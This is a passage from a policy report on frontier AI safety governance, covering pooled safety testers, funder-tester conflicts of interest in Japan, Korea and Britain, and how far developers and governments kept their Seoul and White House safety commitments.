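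Pooling could help with safety because expertise is often useful only in teams. If six countries each have ten qualified testers, none can staff separate teams of fifteen for biology, hacking and loss of control. Together they have enough for all three teams, with fifteen people left over. The testers could also work with the model from the start of training, without negotiating for access.

Belfield describes a similar project led by the United States, with allied governments and companies as partners. It would start with a pilot and grow only gradually. His proposals for regulation suggest how such a project could build in safety:

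1. Before training, the developers write a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, and outside experts review it.
2. They train the model in a few facilities with strong protection against theft. In 2024 no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which should stop organised criminals and disloyal employees.
3. Independent testers examine the finished model.
4. A regulator allows its release only if the tests and safeguards are good enough.

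The most obvious objection is that Leicht's allied laboratory would cost about $125 billion a year, while employing the 60 testers at $400,000 each would cost $24 million, about a five-thousandth as much. Sharing testers is therefore a much better way to address a shortage of safety expertise than building a frontier model.

Control is also difficult. If the testers find a dangerous ability and recommend a six-month delay, a member that has promised its voters an AI service may want to release the model anyway. The country that hosts the computers also physically holds the weights. The project may rarely release anything if every member has a veto, but under majority voting a country could end up paying for a model it considers unsafe. Belfield's version would also leave the United States in charge, which governments that lost access to Fable in June 2026 would find hard to accept.

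A new frontier developer could also make the race more dangerous, because members would join partly for competitiveness and would have a reason to keep up with OpenAI even when caution called for slowing down. CeSIA took part in the blueprint even though it also helped to launch the campaign for red lines. Supporters can answer that the race is already under way and that a public developer could show that stricter safety practices work. This is plausible if the members agree in advance to fall behind when necessary, but many of them would be funding the project to avoid falling behind.

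### When the funder is also the judge

In several governments, the ministry that has spent billions on a national model also employs the people who test it, and will not want them to call the model dangerous.

Japan's industry ministry is giving 387.3 billion yen (about $2.4 billion) to a project run by a SoftBank-led consortium to develop a domestic model that will control robots (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project*, 2026). The ministry and the Digital Agency also oversee the organisation that houses the secretariat of the Japan AI Safety Institute, according to a presentation by the institute (2026).

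In South Korea, one law both provides for a safety institute and supports the AI industry. The science ministry is also spending 1.46 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on chips that three companies, including Kakao, will operate, according to the OECD. The ministry announced this spending in July 2025 and, five months later, announced that a Kakao model had done well in the safety institute's test. That result may well be correct, but the ministry had an interest in it, so a sceptical customer abroad would want someone else to repeat the test.

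Britain's DSIT likewise runs both AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to support British AI companies. The conflict of interest has mattered less so far because AISI mostly tests foreign models.

Japan has had this problem with nuclear power, which until 2012 was both promoted by the industry ministry and regulated by an agency within it. After the Fukushima disaster, a parliamentary commission found that the regulators had become too close to the companies they supervised, and the government moved regulation to a new, more independent body. Japan's AI institute has no power to approve or ban a model, so the conflict is less serious for now. It would become more serious if the government used the institute's findings to enforce the penalties it is planning.

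Complete separation is hard for a small country, because two bodies would compete for the same few specialists. A government could instead keep its testers where they are and have a foreign institute test the models it funds. For example, the Korean institute could test the SoftBank consortium's model while the Japanese institute tested LG's. Each might test the other country's model leniently in the hope of similar treatment, so both should publish their criteria before the test and their detailed results afterwards, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. If the models are open-weight, other researchers could then repeat most of the tests.

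As with South Korea's chips, the funder also has leverage that an independent institute lacks. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reports that the SoftBank consortium will get further money only if development progresses. The industry ministry could also require a satisfactory result on a foreign safety test.

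## Do developers and governments keep the commitments?

The Seoul signatories were due to publish their safety frameworks by February 2025, a commitment anyone can check without a laboratory. Four companies later joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is an American non-profit that tests AI models and first proposed such frameworks in 2023.

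### Who published a framework

| Signatories | Published | Did not publish |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| Smaller national developers | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Chinese companies | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |

Half of the smaller national developers kept the promise, compared with nine of the eleven American companies and none of the three Chinese ones. Samsung is a borderline case. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Samsung has published a safety framework for on-device AI, and that IBM has summarised its existing practices without covering severe risks. METR counts neither among the twelve companies with published policies. The list already had the same twelve in March 2025, so none of the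 companies that missed the deadline caught up during the rest of the year.

Mistral still hadn't published a framework by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies, and Mistral came last, with an F in five of the six subjects. A company that doubts existential risks will do badly in one of those subjects, "existential safety", but Mistral also failed on risk assessment, current harms and governance. The index covers no other smaller national developers, so it doesn't show whether Samsung or the Technology Innovation Institute has published anything since.

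The promise to publish a framework had no exemption for companies whose models are behind the frontier, so Mistral can't easily use that as an excuse. It may have a framework that the public can't see, because it signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give one to the AI Office. That would help the regulator, but it wouldn't fulfill the promise to publish.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

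A company can keep its promise to publish a safety framework even if the framework commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion it didn't mention, 50 for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100 for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

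| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (highest) | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of the twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

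The last row shows a hypothetical company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion. It would score three times the median. All the frameworks are public, so a small company could copy the wording for almost nothing.

Keeping the promises would cost more. G42 scored 90 per cent on outside review because it committed to an external audit every year. By the earlier estimate, even a basic audit would cost a company with $40 million in revenue almost 1 per cent of that revenue each year. A company may therefore score low because it was careless or because it promised only what it could afford.

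G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, but Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They also based their criteria on SaferAI's earlier work. A framework written with SaferAI's help would probably do well on those criteria even if it was scored fairly.

The scores are also weak evidence of how companies behave. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company that tests carefully but writes little about it would score too low. The researchers checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work, so a company could earn credit for a risk threshold that is far too high.

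### When Naver, G42 and Cohere would stop

The most demanding promise companies made in Seoul was that they would not develop or deploy a model whose severe risks they can't reduce. The next table compares the three frameworks on that point, using METR's comparison and SaferAI's scoring notes.

| | Naver | G42 | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers covered | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Biological weapons; hacking | Malware; child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination; insecure code |
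| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | No | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting a release | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | No | Yes | No |
| Timing of tests | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | Results reported to managers at least every six months | No schedule |
| Who is responsible for risk | The board or its risk committee makes the final decision | A committee of four senior managers | The chief scientist, on behalf of the chief executive |

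Suppose G42, Naver and Cohere each find that their new model gives a beginner effective help with a biological weapon, and that their safeguards don't prevent it. G42's model would have crossed a threshold in the company's framework, which mentions a person with "only introductory biology experience", and the framework has conditions for halting both the release and further development. Naver's framework has conditions for halting the release, but it doesn't define a threshold, so an outsider can't tell when they apply. Cohere's framework has neither a defined threshold nor conditions for halting, so the decision would depend entirely on its managers.

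Cohere's framework leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and AI that copies itself because, the company says, research on their likelihood is still immature. That view of the research is defensible, but it is a weak reason not to test, since testing is one way to improve the evidence. Cohere did better than any other company on one criterion, explaining how it ranks harms by likelihood and severity. Its framework suits a business customer worried about insecure code much better than a government worried about pathogens.

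Even G42's promise is weaker than the table suggests. Stelling and colleagues scored only four companies at 50 per cent or more for their commitment to halt, and G42 was not one of them. G42 also describes its safeguards in detail for the first three of its four danger levels, but not for the highest.

Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework. METR counts nine frameworks with thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have all three, which are the main elements of the promise to stop.

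Some of the six have since retreated. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. If the leaders will pause only when their rivals do, a smaller developer that is already behind has little commercial reason to promise more.

### The White House pledges

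An earlier set of pledges allows a comparison between the leading laboratories and other companies. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary pledges to the White House, covering areas such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and reporting what their models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using only what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

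OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

Cohere, the only smaller national developer in the study, scored 43 per cent, which is probably too generous. It got full marks for the pledge on marking AI-generated sound and images, but Wang and colleagues explain that many companies passed this part because they don't make such models. Without those four questions, Cohere scored on 9 of the remaining 26, or 35 per cent. It was also one of eleven companies that got nothing for protecting model weights. Some of them may have good security that they prefer not to describe in public, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points.

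### Size, incentive or help?

Company size explains little of the gap. Apple and Nvidia, among the most valuable companies in the world, scored 13 and 50 per cent on the White House pledges, while Anthropic, which was far smaller than either, scored 80. In SaferAI's study, Nvidia's framework got 16 per cent, less than G42's. What a company makes probably matters more. Apple and Salesforce sell many things besides AI models, and Wang and colleagues point out that some of the pledges are a poor fit for companies whose main business isn't developing models.

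The companies that signed first also scored higher, averaging 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed two months later. But six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The seventh, Inflection AI, scored 37 per cent, so signing early doesn't seem to have been enough to ensure a high score.

Help from other companies is a more promising explanation. The forum publishes technical guides on how to put safety frameworks into practice, and its members share information about threats. SaferAI's scores show a similar split. The frameworks of the six forum members average 24 per cent, and those of the other six average 14 per cent. Without G42, which had help from SaferAI rather than the forum, the second average falls to 12 per cent. Only about 3 percentage points of the 34-point White House gap come from the scoring itself, because one of the 30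 questions gave companies a point for belonging to a group that shares information on risks.

The forum's members may also have been more careful before they joined. They build the most capable models, so governments and journalists watch them closely, and companies that already take safety seriously are more likely to join such a group. Amazon and Meta both scored 67 per cent, but they joined only seven months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so the forum's help is unlikely to account for most of their scores.

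Mistral's record is the best evidence that incentives matter. The company raised €1.7 billion in 2025 and could certainly have paid a few people to write a framework, but it didn't. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also hasn't completed the OECD's questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, which would cost much less. It has signed the EU code, which helps it comply with a law that carries fines. Mistral seems to do this work only when a regulator can demand it.

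The evidence doesn't firmly distinguish between the three explanations, especially as both studies can miss safety work that companies don't publicise. A large laboratory has staff who write up its safety work, while a small one may do similar work and never describe it. Still, incentives are probably the main reason some companies published nothing, and expert help probably made a difference to what the others wrote. A government could provide both quite cheaply. Canada, for example, could make its investment in Cohere conditional on a framework with clear thresholds, and have its safety institute help draft them.

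### What governments have written down

Governments can also fall short of their own promises. In Seoul, they promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, but Schwab and colleagues found hardly any sign of such thresholds in the domestic rules they had mapped by 30 July 2026. Most provisions on evaluation specify a kind of test but no benchmark or failing result.

Governments differ widely in their rules on loss of control. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates oppose AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a real-time off switch. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and under the EU code, developers are not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. No two of these share a threshold. The study covers few international documents, so it may have missed preparatory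 work on shared limits.

Governments have done better at covering the right subjects, since sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the study's four areas. Twenty-two per cent of all the provisions are binding, but the share is much lower for those on evaluation.

| Provisions on evaluation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 136 | 100% |
| Provide for self-assessment | 90 | 66% |
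| Provide for an independent third party | 30 | 22% |
| Are in binding law | 6 | 4% |

Some provisions offer a choice between self-assessment and an outside evaluator, so they appear in both rows. The figures count sections of documents, so they measure strength only roughly. A country that publishes five long guidelines and one strict law will have a low binding share, even if companies worry mostly about the law.

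Self-assessment can work if somebody checks the results, but usually nobody does. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the findings with a named authority. Under the rest, a company that discovered a serious danger could legally keep the report to itself.

The home governments of the smaller developers differ a good deal. Japan covered all four areas without any binding law, though it has since drafted some. Canada and the United Arab Emirates covered every area except the reporting of serious incidents. The Emirates' strongest evaluation provisions come from the central bank and apply to financial institutions, so a bank in Abu Dhabi that buys an AI system may face closer checks than G42 does when it trains a model.

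Many of the prohibitions would also be hard to enforce. Of 39 absolute bans in the study, 27 have no mechanism for detecting a breach. Governments were nearly four times as likely to ban a use of AI as to ban an ability, so they can often act only after somebody has misused a model.

### Does South Korea require evaluation?

Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether South Korea has a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. They write in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, but in their detailed findings they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as one.

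The law's headings favour the summary. The Ministry of Science and ICT's official English contents page (2026) titles Article 30 "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which describes something the state offers. According to Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, companies that provide high-impact AI should "endeavor" to obtain verification and certification beforehand. A company that tried and failed, or decided the cost was too high, would probably not have broken the law. The duty also concerns uses such as hiring and healthcare, so it would not cover a general-purpose model that nobody uses in those areas.

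Article 32, "Obligation to ensure AI safety", does bind developers. According to Baker Botts, it is the basis for the duties on high-performance models, which include identifying and assessing risks.

South Korea therefore requires the developers of very large models to assess risks but only encourages verification by others. The risk assessment could count as an evaluation, since a developer can hardly assess a model properly without testing it. In that case the detailed findings are roughly right but cite the wrong article. The researchers had no fluent Korean reader and relied partly on AI-assisted translation, which can easily blur the difference between "must" and "must endeavour".

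### A first step or a substitute?

Voluntary frameworks have led to binding law for the largest developers. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. Two years later, California passed Senate Bill 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, and the EU code also asks for a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) presents these measures as a sign that governments are converging on the same approach. The voluntary frameworks gave legislators working examples to copy and made it harder for companies to argue that such a requirement was impossible to meet.

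These laws mostly don't apply to the smaller national developers, because most of their models fall below the thresholds in California and South Korea. Mistral probably has binding duties under EU law, but the home countries of Cohere, Naver and G42 don't legally require them to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. For these three, the Seoul commitments have so far served in place of such a law.

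Legal duties could take a long time to arrive. Schwab and colleagues found that governments tend to build institutes first and postpone duties. A Canadian expert they interviewed didn't expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to commercialise the technology. Bills that would make evaluation mandatory were pending in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, but two Chilean experts didn't expect Chile's to advance in its present form.

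Soft rules can have more force than their wording suggests. A Japanese expert told the same researchers that companies read ministry guidance as "obey". If so, a Japanese guideline might change a company's behaviour more than a South Korean law with a small fine and a grace period. But alarm over Mythos has led the Japanese government to start drafting penalties, so the guidelines are not becoming law simply because companies got used to them.

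Turning a pledge into law can also weaken the pledge. Senate Bill 53 lets California fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A company that expects such a law has a reason to write "may" instead of "will" and to leave its thresholds vague. A legislature can avoid this by setting minimum contents for the framework, as the EU code does. The code requires measurable levels of risk, so a signatory couldn't comply with a framework like Naver's or Cohere's, which has no thresholds.

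The record so far supports treating voluntary commitments as a first step only when someone has already set the next step. Wang and colleagues recommend making commitments precise, aiming them at the companies they suit, and requiring a public report on each one, for instance six months after signing. For a small developer, such a report could be a few pages long. If the Paris Call had a six-month reporting rule, Mistral, Cohere and Sakana AI would have to publish their first reports by May 2027.
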